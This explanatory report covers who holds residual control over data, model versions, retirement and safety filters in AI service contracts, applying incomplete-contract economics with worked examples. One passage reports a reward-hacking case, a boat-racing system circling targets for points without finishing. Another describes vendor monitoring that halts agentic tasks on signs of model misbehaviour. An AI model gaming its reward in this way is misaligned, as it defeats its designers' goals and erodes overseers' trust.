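# Who holds residual control over customer data and model behaviour in AI service contracts

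## What an AI service contract covers and which decisions it leaves open

Under an AI service contract, a business or public body (the customer) pays to use an AI model that runs on another company's computers. The seller (the vendor) may have built the model or may only host one that somebody else built. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud divisions.

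The parties to an AI service contract agree terms once, but the vendor keeps changing the product, sometimes every few weeks. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every change, so these contracts are incomplete in the economist's sense, meaning that they do not cover some situations that will arise. Economists call the right to decide what happens in those situations a residual control right. In AI services, it applies to the data a customer sends and the behaviour of the model that processes it.

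### What the customer buys

The customer gets access to the model but does not get its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that make up the model. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 grants a "non-exclusive right to access and use the Services during the Term", and the version that the US General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026 uses the same words. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, give the customer "permission to use the Services". Both companies forbid reverse engineering. The arrangement is close to a software subscription, and the law firm Morgan Lewis describes it that way in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*: the customer pays for access, the vendor maintains the model and caps its liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool.

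Customers can reach the model through an API, an enterprise plan or a cloud marketplace. An API (application programming interface) lets the customer's own software send requests to the vendor. With an enterprise plan, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for Work, employees use the vendor's ready-made application and the customer's administrators manage the accounts. In a cloud marketplace, another company hosts the model, so the customer deals with two vendors. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both host Claude, and OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock on 1 June 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for anything the host changes. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, sort the firms in such a chain by role, from those that provide infrastructure and models to the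 company that faces the end user, and note that one firm may hold several roles. Google, for instance, makes its own models and hosts a rival's.

Private individuals use many of the same models as businesses, but under different contracts. OpenAI last updated its business agreement on 1 December 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The agreement covers the API and the business plans but not consumer services, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to terms. Anthropic also has separate *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The difference matters most for training. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas describes Anthropic's consumer terms as allowing training on users' content unless they switch it off, whereas Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it. Which terms apply depends on the account. Anthropic places its programming tool Claude Code under consumer terms when someone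 uses it through a personal plan, and under commercial terms when the same person uses it through a company's API or work account. The company's contract therefore doesn't cover company data that an employee pastes into a personal account.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a home insurer builds a claims tool on a vendor's API. A policyholder reports a burst pipe and uploads photographs, a plumber's invoice and a letter. The tool sends these to the model with the insurer's instructions to summarise the claim and check it against the policy. The material sent is the input, the model's answer is the output, and together they are the customer content. Under OpenAI's agreement, as captured by ConductAtlas on 19 August 2026, the customer (here, the insurer) "owns all Output". Ownership alone determines little about who may store or view the file.

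The request includes a model name, which the insurer chose and its programmers typed into their code. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which only the vendor can point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently runs. OpenAI moved it in June, August and October 2026, and recommends other models for production use. The name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot.

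Anthropic undertakes not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model snapshot, and releases any new version under a new model ID. The insurer cannot change the weights either, unless the vendor sells fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. A vendor can also withdraw fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 6 January 2027 as the date its remaining self-serve fine-tuning customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

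A fixed snapshot does not guarantee fixed behaviour, because the vendor also runs, and can change, the software between the weights and the customer. This software includes a router, which directs each request, and sampling logic, which picks the words of the answer from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic acknowledges that such updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior" under an unchanged name. The differences can also be larger, as when OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault on 25 September 2026 that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. OpenAI kept the model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer using either model could have received different readings of the same photo of a water-stained ceiling on the 24th and the 26th without changing its own code. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*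 (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, and concludes that the model and the deployed system are no longer easy to separate.

The insurer has most control over the settings. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with each request) and can often choose how much reasoning effort the model spends. The vendor writes the system prompt for its own applications, and Anthropic publishes the one it uses for Claude Fable 5 in the Claude apps. The vendor also decides which settings exist. For example, OpenAI does not let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, so a team that had relied on a low temperature for steady answers would have to find another way to get them.

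A safety filter is a check, inside the model or around it, that blocks, alters or redirects requests and answers. A claim file about arson could trigger one because it contains details of accelerants. The insurer can add its own filters. It can also decide in advance what happens after a refusal, since Anthropic lets developers redirect requests refused by Claude Fable 5's filter to another Claude model. But the insurer may not remove the vendor's filter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", while Anthropic lists its safety classifiers, the programs that flag risky content, among the parts it may change while keeping the same model name.

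Finally, the vendor may keep a record of customer content. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the vendor does not store their content after answering a request. Other customers start with the vendor's defaults, which can change. OpenAI, for example, keeps cached prompts so that repeated material costs less to process. On 29 May 2026 it changed the default for organisations without ZDR from holding these prompts in memory to retaining them for 24 hours. An insurer without ZDR that had never changed the setting was therefore moved to the new default.

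### The documents that make up the contract

The insurer's contract consists of several documents, which differ in who can change them after the parties have agreed.

| Document | What it settles for the insurer | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Products, quantities, price, length of the term | Both parties, by agreement |
| Main agreement | Ownership of content, confidentiality, liability, termination | The vendor, by posting an update, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise |
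| Service-specific terms | Extra rules for particular products or models | Usually the vendor, on its website |
| Data processing addendum | Handling of personal data, including by subcontractors | The vendor drafts it; the customer may object to a new subcontractor |
| Usage policy | What the customer may use the service for | Usually the vendor, on its website |
| Technical documentation | Model names, settings, retirement dates | The vendor, by editing the page |

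Most customers can negotiate the order form, and large ones can also renegotiate the main agreement. In its agreement for the US government, OpenAI accepted that material changes take effect only once both sides have signed them. Anthropic may update its standard commercial terms, and the changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately where the law has changed.

OpenAI's May 2025 text gives more protection to customers with a signed order form. Updates to the agreement and the policies do not apply to an order form that both parties signed before OpenAI gave notice, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a newly launched feature. An order placed through an automated web page has no such protection. Two insurers with the same product could therefore be under different rules if only one of them had a signed order form.

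The supplementary documents deserve as much attention as the main agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, bar customers from using its image features "to solicit or infer private or sensitive information about a person". An insurer that wanted the model to judge a claimant's health from a photograph would find the relevant restriction there, not in the main agreement. The same document requires API customers to follow the technical documentation, and OpenAI warrants in the May 2025 agreement that the services will conform to that documentation "in all material respects". OpenAI therefore writes, and can revise, the standard that a customer would have to use to prove a defect.

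These web documents also grow. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2024), effective 4 September, had one section, on notices to employees and their consent. By November 2026 the document had seven sections.

### Four decisions a 2024 contract did not foresee

Four later decisions matter most to a customer like the insurer: whether the vendor trains on the customer's content, whether it stores and inspects that content, when it replaces or retires the model, and how it changes the filters and permitted uses. Contracts from two years ago barely addressed these decisions. Morgan Lewis wrote in April 2026 that many technology agreements from that time covered AI, if at all, through a generic disclaimer.

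OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) stated, "We will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services." The Services Agreement that replaced them on 31 May 2025 adds an exception for customers who explicitly agree. Under Anthropic's Development Partner Program, which was not in its 2024 service terms, a customer can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train models on whatever the customer submits. Participation is voluntary, so the customer keeps the decision, but in practice it may fall to whoever manages the account settings rather than the people who negotiated the contract.

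The customer has less say over storage. Anthropic may now designate certain models as "Covered Models", and a customer who uses one agrees that Anthropic may retain its inputs and outputs and review them for safety. The clause expressly overrides earlier promises of zero data retention (ZDR). It also applies to customers on Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI, where Anthropic's technology otherwise gives it no access to their inputs and outputs. For example, an insurer that obtained a ZDR commitment in 2024 would lose it when using a Covered Model but keep it for other models.

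Retirement is a different case, because any careful lawyer in 2024 would have expected the model to be withdrawn some day, but could not have known the date or the successor. GPT-4o's snapshot of 13 May 2024 was a natural choice for a claims tool built that year. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would shut the snapshot down on 23 October. The substitute it now lists, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out only on 9 July. A customer following that recommendation therefore had six months' notice of the shutdown but about fifteen weeks to test the replacement. Hopkins and colleagues observe that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to move to another.

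Filters have changed in what they look for as well as in how strict they are. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced misalignment monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour by the model during long agentic tasks and can stop a conversation for review. The claims tool might therefore halt halfway through a file even though neither the insurer nor the policyholder had done anything wrong. OpenAI's 2023 terms allowed the company to suspend access if the law required it, if there was a credible risk of harm or liability, or if a customer had repeatedly or materially broken its policies. The risk-of-harm ground might be read broadly enough to cover such a stop, but the terms included no procedure for cases where the model's own behaviour is the concern, and no deadline for finishing the review.

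## The theory of residual control and what it predicts

According to one economic theory, whoever controls the decisions a contract leaves open, such as the deadline for misalignment reviews, also influences how much the other side invests beforehand. An AI vendor's customer invests by building a business process around the vendor's model.

### Why contracts have gaps

In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) sets out the three causes economists usually give for gaps in contracts. The parties may fail to foresee an event, as with the misalignment reviews. They may foresee it but find it too expensive to describe every variant. An insurer and a vendor could list each kind of claim file that a safety filter might stop, with a remedy for each, but the legal fees would soon exceed the cost of the harm. Or a clause may depend on facts that a court cannot verify, as when a vendor promises that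 a successor model will be "as good" as the old one.

These causes do not explain every gap. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, point out that parties often leave out events that they can both foresee and describe. The retirement of a model is one such event. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), surveying the literature in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that some omissions may be tactical. A party with private information may avoid raising a subject because doing so would reveal that information. For example, a vendor with a retirement date in mind has a reason not to propose a retirement clause.

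### The property-rights model

The property-rights model is the standard account of who decides when a contract is silent. Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for this work, traces it to the summer of 1983 in his prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish specific rights, which the contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract has no clause on further runs, the printer decides whether to do one, because it owns the press.

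The model builds on four premises:

1. Each side invests early, and the contract cannot require or reimburse the investment. It may be too complex to describe, or it may consist of effort that no court can check.
2. The contract cannot settle in advance the later decision on which the investment depends. Once the time comes, the choice is clear, and the parties can bargain over it at no cost and with the same information.
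3. If the bargaining fails, the party with residual control decides alone. Control therefore sets each side's fallback, meaning what it gets without a deal.
4. Each side foresees all this when it decides how much to invest. A party with a poor fallback expects a poor bargain and invests less.

Under these premises, the later decision is always efficient. The extra print run goes ahead whenever it is worth more than it costs, whoever owns the press, and ownership affects only how the parties divide the gain. The loss occurs earlier, when parties forgo relationship-specific investments, which are worth much less if the relationship ends or changes. Hold-up occurs when one party uses its control over a later decision to take part of the return on the other's investment.

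Earlier economists had described hold-up and recommended that the two firms merge. Grossman and Hart objected that a merger only moves the problem, because the buyer gains control and invests more, but the manager of the purchased firm loses control and invests less.

### A worked example

Suppose the insurer can build its claims tool around the vendor's current model for $30,000. The money pays for instructions tuned to that model, test files and staff training, all useless with another model. The tool yields $50,000 if the current model stays available and nothing if the vendor retires it. The project is worth doing, since the $50,000 yield exceeds the cost.

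Suppose the vendor has the right to retire the model. The two sides bargain after the insurer has spent its 30 and cannot get it back, so they bargain over the full 50 rather than the profit of 20. With an equal split, the vendor gets 25 for keeping the model running and the insurer keeps 25, which is 5 less than it spent. The insurer foresees this loss and never builds the tool, so the vendor doesn't get its 25 either. If the insurer instead has the right to keep the model, it doesn't need the vendor's agreement, so it builds the tool, collects the full 50 and nets 20.

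The vendor can be the victim too. Suppose a successor model costs it 30 to develop and saves it 50 in running costs, but only if it can switch the old model off. If the vendor may retire the old model freely, it develops the successor and nets 20, but if the insurer may insist on keeping the old model, the vendor must pay 25 for the insurer's consent and loses 5 on the project.

| Who decides on retirement | Customer's integration (cost 30) | Vendor's successor (cost 30) |
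|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Returns 25; the customer does not invest | Returns 50; the vendor invests and nets 20 |
| Customer | Returns 50; the customer invests and nets 20 | Returns 25; the vendor does not invest |

These figures assume that the parties split the gains from a deal equally, and that without a deal the party in control uses its right. In the first case the vendor retires the model, and in the mirror case the insurer keeps it. The split need not be equal for the result to hold. The insurer needs more than three-fifths of the 50 to make a profit, so giving the vendor two-fifths or more is enough to stop the project. The threat to retire the model matters more, because a vendor that lost nothing by running the old model might not carry it out, although even a small running cost would give it a reason to.

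A discount at signing would not help. The insurer would receive it whether or not it built the tool, so spending 30 on the tool would still return 25.

The bargaining premise is also too generous for many customers. A small firm on standard terms may have nobody to bargain with. In that case the vendor retires the model, and a customer that has already built its tool loses the full 30, even if it would have paid for another year. Grossman and Hart exclude this outcome by assuming that renegotiation costs nothing, but acknowledge that costly renegotiation would add losses of this second kind.

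### Which side should have control

Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose investment is more important. If both investments matter and the assets are separable, each party should control its own assets. The right to retire a model cannot be split this way, because the vendor either may switch the model off or may not.

An investment's "importance" here means how much it depends on who has control, not simply its size. If the successor saved the vendor 500 instead of 50, the vendor would develop it even if it had to give half the saving to the insurer. With an equal split, control changes the outcome only for projects that cost more than half of what they return.

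Control can also encourage too much investment. Suppose the claims tool costs only 20 to build and returns 50, but keeping the old model running would cost the vendor 60. The vendor should retire the model, because keeping it would cost more than the tool returns. But if the insurer can insist on keeping the model, it still has a motive to build the tool. Without the tool, the insurer would give up its right for 30, half of the vendor's saving. With the tool, it could refuse anything below 50 and would receive 55, which is 50 plus half of the remaining 10. Spending 20 on a tool that nobody will use therefore raises its payment by 25. Grossman and Hart warn of this kind of distortion and do not claim that control by the main investor is always best.

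Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extend the model to any number of people and assets. They illustrate it with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine, and a tycoon, the only possible client, values the resulting service at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later reach agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects a third of the 240, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can do without this particular skipper. He splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, so he learns the cuisine. Giving control to someone who invests nothing can therefore make sense if everyone has to deal with that person anyway.

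An insurer that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock may be in the chef's position. If Amazon and Anthropic can each withdraw the model, the insurer keeps less than 17 of its 50 under an equal three-way split.

The same arithmetic counts against customers who want a say over a model they share. In a single contract, the rule might well favour the insurer, if its spending depends more on control than the vendor's does. But the vendor runs one model for many customers. If each of them can insist on the old version, the vendor saves nothing until all of them agree. With one customer it keeps 25 of its saving of 50. With four customers it keeps 10, and with 999 it keeps 0.05. To recover a cost of 30 from a thousandth share, it would need a saving of 30,000. A customer that had built nothing on the old model could demand as much for its consent as one that had built a great deal.

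Hart and Moore prove more generally that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. Their proof assumes that investments improve people's skills and not the asset itself, and they note that the result may fail otherwise. Much of a vendor's spending goes into the asset, so the result does not strictly cover AI models, but the arithmetic of the shrinking share still applies.

A majority vote among the customers would remove the vetoes, but it would barely increase the customers' incentive to invest. Hart and Moore analyse the case of one large investor and many small, replaceable ones. Under their formula, if there are 999 customers and the vendor has control, the vendor receives the full return on each extra dollar it invests, and each customer receives half the return on its own. If the customers control the model by majority vote, the vendor's share drops to half, while each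 customer's rises from 50% to about 50.05%. Hart and Moore conclude that the large investor should have all the control, even if the small investors' total spending matters as much as the large investor's.

The theory therefore predicts that vendors will keep control over when shared models are retired, and that this is often efficient. It also predicts a drawback, because customers will invest less in work that depends on one such model than they would if they could count on it staying available. They may prefer work that they can move to another vendor, although Hart and Moore do not address the choice between kinds of investment. The case against vetoes does not apply to a copy of the model that the vendor runs for a single customer. Nor does it rule out a guaranteed minimum life for each model, which is a specific right that the vendor can plan around.

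### Control, ownership and access

Grossman and Hart treat ownership and control as practically the same thing. That works for a printing press but not for an AI service, where the customer may own the content while the vendor sets the default for storing it. Data are also hard to fit into this view because two parties can hold the same file at once, and economists have had to build separate models for data. Tirole describes ownership as a bundle of decision rights, each of which lets its holder choose from an allowed set of actions. For AI services, asking who holds each decision right is more useful than asking who owns the model or the data.

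Physical access to an asset is also distinct from the right to use it. Hart and Moore define control as the right to exclude others from an asset, and a company that runs the servers can usually do so. Anthropic can reach the content on its own machines, but by default it may not train on it. With Covered Models on Bedrock, it has a right to review content that it could not otherwise see.

A party can also have the right to decide and still leave the decision to somebody else. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the outcome real authority. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as a manager, face several projects with unknown payoffs. Both can make an effort to learn the payoffs. If the principal learns them, she picks the project she prefers.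 If only the agent learns them, she approves the agent's recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out worse.

If the principal learns the payoffs with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose a busy principal has a 10% chance of learning the payoffs and the agent has an 80% chance. The agent then effectively decides 72% of the time, despite having no formal authority.

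Aghion and Tirole write about hierarchies inside organisations, but many AI customers are in much the same position as the principal in their model. The insurer is free to choose the replacement for its GPT-4o snapshot, but it has other systems to look after and little time for tests, so it may just accept the one that OpenAI lists. In the model, overload and urgency are among the factors that shift real authority towards the agent. A contractual right to object to a change is therefore worth little to a customer that cannot evaluate the change in time.

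In the model, closer supervision makes the agent put less effort into finding good projects, because the principal is more likely to know enough to overrule the agent.

### The Maskin–Tirole objection

The parties in the property-rights model can foresee hold-up, which raises the question of why they don't write a contract that prevents it. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, address this question with a theorem. To decide whether to invest, the parties must already have some idea of their possible payoffs, even if they cannot describe the events behind them. They can therefore write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, using a procedure that gives each side a reason to report truthfully. If the procedure works, the parties do as well as they would if they could describe the future, so their inability to describe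 it no longer explains why the allocation of control matters.

Tirole's survey illustrates such a procedure with a research contract, adapted here to an AI vendor and the insurer. The vendor can spend 30 to develop a model that will be worth 50 to the insurer, but nobody can yet describe that model. Under the contract, the vendor will later present a model, which the insurer can either buy for 40 or refuse and pay nothing. The contract also forbids any further dealing. The insurer will accept a good model because refusing would leave it with nothing. The vendor therefore expects to net 10, so it develops the model.

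The weak point is the ban on further dealing. If the parties can renegotiate, the insurer can refuse a good model as though it were useless, then offer to buy it under a new agreement. If they split the gain equally, the price falls to 25. The vendor expects this, so it does not spend the 30. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that the parties' freedom to replace their contract severely limits what built-in revision clauses can achieve. Tirole also cites work by Che and Hausch on investments that, like the vendor's in this example, mainly benefit the other side. Once renegotiation is possible, the best contract does no better than having none under some conditions.

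Maskin and Tirole answer that fully rational parties could in principle commit not to renegotiate. Their result holds in the usual models even with renegotiation, provided the parties are at least slightly risk-averse. They accept that drafting and enforcement costs matter in practice but object that the models do not explain how. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds to them with a model meant to give incompleteness a rigorous basis.

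For AI services, the objection is strongest where a simple clause could settle the matter. A snapshot has a name and a date, so a contract can easily require the vendor to keep it available until the end of 2028, or let the customer extend its life at a fixed price. If such clauses are missing, it is unlikely to be because nobody could describe the event. The cost of maintaining a shared model for one customer and the vendor's bargaining power are more plausible reasons. The property-rights model is more convincing for decisions that are hard to describe in advance, such as what a filter should block two years from now.

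Hart later developed a different explanation of incompleteness. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, connects the change to Maskin and Tirole's criticism that the original approach had no explicit theory of why contracts are incomplete. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, suggest that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to. A party that feels short-changed "shades", meaning that it cuts back on its own performance. A flexible contract lets the parties adapt to events better than a rigid one does, but it leaves more room for disappointment and quarrels.

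In an experiment published under the same main title, *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. Participants frequently chose rigid contracts, even though these ruled out some trades and the standard theory would favour flexible contracts. The finding is relevant to any clause that lets a vendor alter its service at will. A customer that resents a change to a filter might stop sending error reports or move its next project elsewhere without explanation. It is less certain how far companies behave like the people in an experiment.

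Control still matters under this newer approach. In Hart's *Holdup, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, a fixed price works well in normal times, but one side holds up the other when costs or values turn out to be exceptional. Owning the right assets reduces the temptation to do this, even when the contract can cover every investment. Hart's *Noncontractible Investments and Reference Points* returns to procedures like the offer at 40. A take-it-or-leave-it offer by the seller solves the investment problem if nobody shades or renegotiates. With shading, the same offer creates losses, and asset ownership can help even when the parties can use more elaborate procedures.

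In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1999) makes the separate criticism that the Hart–Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. Vendors and their customers are firms, but the worked example treats each as a single person with a single budget.

### Evidence from the insurance trade

The theory is hard to test. Its predictions depend on how much an extra unit of investment would return under each allocation of control, and Antràs (2013), in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, notes that such returns are generally unobservable. Data on which firms own which suppliers are also scarce. Trade researchers have made more progress on this second problem, because customs records in some countries show whether the exporter and importer belong to the same company.

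Grossman and Hart took their own evidence from the American insurance industry. When an agent sells a policy, either the agent or the insurance company owns the client list, and the owner decides who may approach the client at renewal. An agent who handles a claim quickly this year makes the client more likely to renew next year, when the agent earns another commission. If the company owns the list, it can ruin the return on that effort by raising its prices or cutting its service in the region. If the agent owns the list, he can move the client to another insurer, so the company has less reason to spend on advertising and training.

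The theory therefore predicts that agents will own the customer list where renewals depend heavily on their effort, and that companies will own it where they do not. Property and casualty policies are mostly short and come up for renewal often, whereas life policies tend to run longer. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12% in life insurance. The same pattern appears within life insurance. In one survey, 46.2% of agents said they frequently placed term policies, which last a few years, with companies that let the agent own the list, compared with 19.4% for whole-life policies.

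These figures, from the 1970s and 1980s, agree with the theory but do not separate it from other explanations. Nobody measured the agents' effort or its returns. Grossman and Hart themselves discuss a rival account by the economist Howard Marvel, in which companies that advertise heavily restrict their agents to stop them from passing clients attracted by the advertising to a cheaper insurer. Some of the same correlations fit both accounts.

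The client list is nevertheless a good parallel for AI services. An insurance agent who owns his client list can work hard for a client because he does not depend on one insurer's later decisions. A customer that keeps its instructions, test files and records in a form that another vendor's model can use is similarly protected and has a similar reason to keep improving them.

### Uses of the theory for AI

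Economists and computer scientists have applied incomplete contract theory to AI in several ways, not all of which concern vendors and customers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat an AI system and its designer as the parties to a contract. The contract is the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour in training and is incomplete because designers cannot anticipate every situation. They cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system circled the targets without ever finishing the race. In an AI service contract, both parties are organisations and the model is what they contract about, so the question of who may retire the model would remain open even if it were perfectly obedient.

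*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the property-rights model to the inside of firms. A headquarters deals with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager has local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and the café is worth little without it. As long as that knowledge stays in the manager's head, she should also own the café. Ownership gives her something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, so she has a stronger reason to learn more. Owning the café would not strengthen headquarters' incentives, because it cannot run the café without her.

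Central ownership has the advantage of coordination. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of the cafés multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the share of the return from working with headquarters that she could achieve alone. If headquarters takes over, her incentive gains (λ − 1)/6 from coordination but loses α/2 because she no longer has the fallback of working alone. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. For a manager who could achieve a fifth of the return alone, this means coordination must raise the return by more than 60%.

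Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours central control because it turns local knowledge into records and model weights that headquarters can copy, and helps headquarters process what it collects. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also give local decision-makers knowledge they previously lacked. For example, a restaurant owner with a capable model could do the demand forecasting that once required a head office. He adds that competition between several models would limit the developers' power to centralise control.

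The reasoning on both sides of this debate extends to service contracts, though neither side addresses them. The insurer's instructions and corrections record how its best claims handlers think. This know-how used to leave the insurer only when an employee did. If the vendor could learn from the instructions and corrections, it could use the know-how to serve the insurer's competitors. The insurer would then have a weaker fallback in later bargaining and less reason to put its best work into the tool. Goldfarb's point also applies, because the tool gives the insurer skills it never had.

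*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to a dispute over AI services. It asks who should decide whether a user's AI agent may operate the user's account on another company's platform. For instance, the claims tool might use the insurer's account on a repair network's website to book a plumber. The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform can block agents at will, the user and the agent provider invest too little because they fear losing access after adapting their systems. If the user has an unconditional right to send an agent, hold-up is less of a problem, but the agent provider spends too little on safety because other people bear some of the harm.

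Zhang and Xu propose a conditional rule under which the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable standards, such as clear authorisation by the user and limits on the number of requests, but may refuse one that does not. In their simulations this rule wastes less value than either extreme, though the simulations only illustrate the model and do not estimate any real dispute. A similar rule could let a vendor retire a model once its successor has passed an agreed test. If customers share the model, the same test would have to apply to all of them, because a separate test for each customer could bring the vetoes back.

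## What fills the silence: reserved discretion, incorporated policies and the law

In the property-rights model, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Published AI terms leave less open than they appear to. When they promise nothing about a matter such as how many requests a customer may send per minute, the vendor has often reserved that decision in another clause or put it in a policy that it can rewrite. Different legal limits apply to a reserved decision, a policy the vendor can rewrite, and a real gap.

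### Four cases that look like silence

A specific right is one the contract spells out. Under its May 2025 agreement, for example, OpenAI must delete customer content within thirty days of termination, except content it must keep by law, has agreed to keep or considers abusive.

A contract reserves discretion when it expressly lets one party decide something later. For example, OpenAI "may update the Services periodically", and Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Customers have some discretion too. They can end Anthropic's standard terms at any time, whereas Anthropic must give thirty days' notice.

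A policy incorporated by reference is a separate document that becomes part of the contract because the main agreement names it. OpenAI's 2023 business terms incorporated its named policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". The 2025 agreement narrowed this to three named policies. Technical documentation can set terms in a similar way. OpenAI defines a customer's usage limits as those in the order form or the documentation, so if the order form has no limit on requests, OpenAI can lower the documented limit by editing a web page.

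A true gap exists when neither the main agreement nor any incorporated document covers the question. Usage data, such as how many requests a customer sends and when, comes close. If the home insurer's requests triple overnight, the vendor can infer that a storm has hit its policyholders. Request counts are not customer content, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's main agreement has a clause on who may use them. OpenAI's addendum for US government customers does distinguish "System Data" from customer content, and it excludes System Data from a promise to keep content in the United States.

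| Clause or question | Case | Who decides later |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of content after termination (OpenAI, May 2025) | Specific right | Nobody, apart from the listed exceptions |
| Leaving after a material cut in functionality (OpenAI, in force in August 2026) | Specific right | The customer, within five business days of notice |
| Whether a change to the terms is material (OpenAI, May 2025) | Reserved discretion | OpenAI, "in its sole judgment" |
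| Which models are Covered Models (Anthropic, November 2026) | Reserved discretion | Anthropic |
| Permitted uses (both companies) | Incorporated policy | The vendor, subject to notice |
| Use of request counts and timings (both companies) | Close to a true gap | The law, and in practice the vendor |

In the economic model, reserved discretion is not a residual right, because the contract has already assigned the decision. But it gives the vendor the same advantage in later bargaining that ownership would.

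The legal difference can determine how much notice a customer gets. Anthropic's Commercial Terms, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates to 17 June 2025, include its usage policy and service-specific terms, so a change to either document appears to need the thirty days' notice that applies to the terms as a whole. But adding a model to the list of Covered Models is not an amendment, and the clause has no notice period. Either a change to those documents or an addition to the list could end the insurer's zero data retention (ZDR) for a model it already uses.

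A contract can also fix which version of a policy applies. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement applies the policies in effect on the date of the agreement, the most recent order or the most recent renewal, whichever is latest, unless the customer starts using a newly added service. Another clause lets OpenAI update its policies by posting them. The two clauses conflict for a customer that ordered through an automated page, because it lacks the protection of a signed order form.

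If other rules of interpretation do not settle this kind of uncertainty, California's civil code resolves it against the party that caused it, usually the drafter. That could help an OpenAI customer. Anthropic's terms weaken the argument for its customers by providing that neither party counts as the drafter.

Government buyers have obtained clearer protection against later changes to the documents their contracts incorporate. Under an earlier government version of OpenAI's terms, material changes to its policies did not apply unless the customer accepted them, although using a new service counted as acceptance. Anthropic's government terms attach the data processing addendum as it stood when the order began.

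### Which document prevails

When two documents in a contract conflict, a precedence clause determines which one applies. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, the main agreement and finally the policies. The government version of April 2026 has the same ranking, so the standard agreement now in force probably keeps it. The OpenAI *Service terms* of 13 November 2026 likewise state that they "will control" in a conflict with the customer's agreement. Anthropic also gives its *Service Specific Terms* priority for the services they cover.

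As a result, a document on the vendor's website outranks the agreement that the customer accepted. OpenAI's usage policy, however, ranks below the main agreement, so a new restriction on use in that policy should give way to an express promise in the main agreement, whereas a restriction in the service terms would not.

The two OpenAI clauses may conflict. The *Service terms* define the agreement they override as including any "other agreement you have with us governing your use of the Services". That could be read to include a negotiated order form, which OpenAI's ranking puts first. If the insurer has negotiated a special promise, it would be safer for the order form to name the *Service terms* and say that the promise prevails over them.

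Anthropic's Commercial Terms do not specify where order forms rank among the contract documents. They allow amendments that both parties sign, but the Covered Models clause expressly overrides earlier retention promises, so a later web document may override a signed zero data retention (ZDR) commitment.

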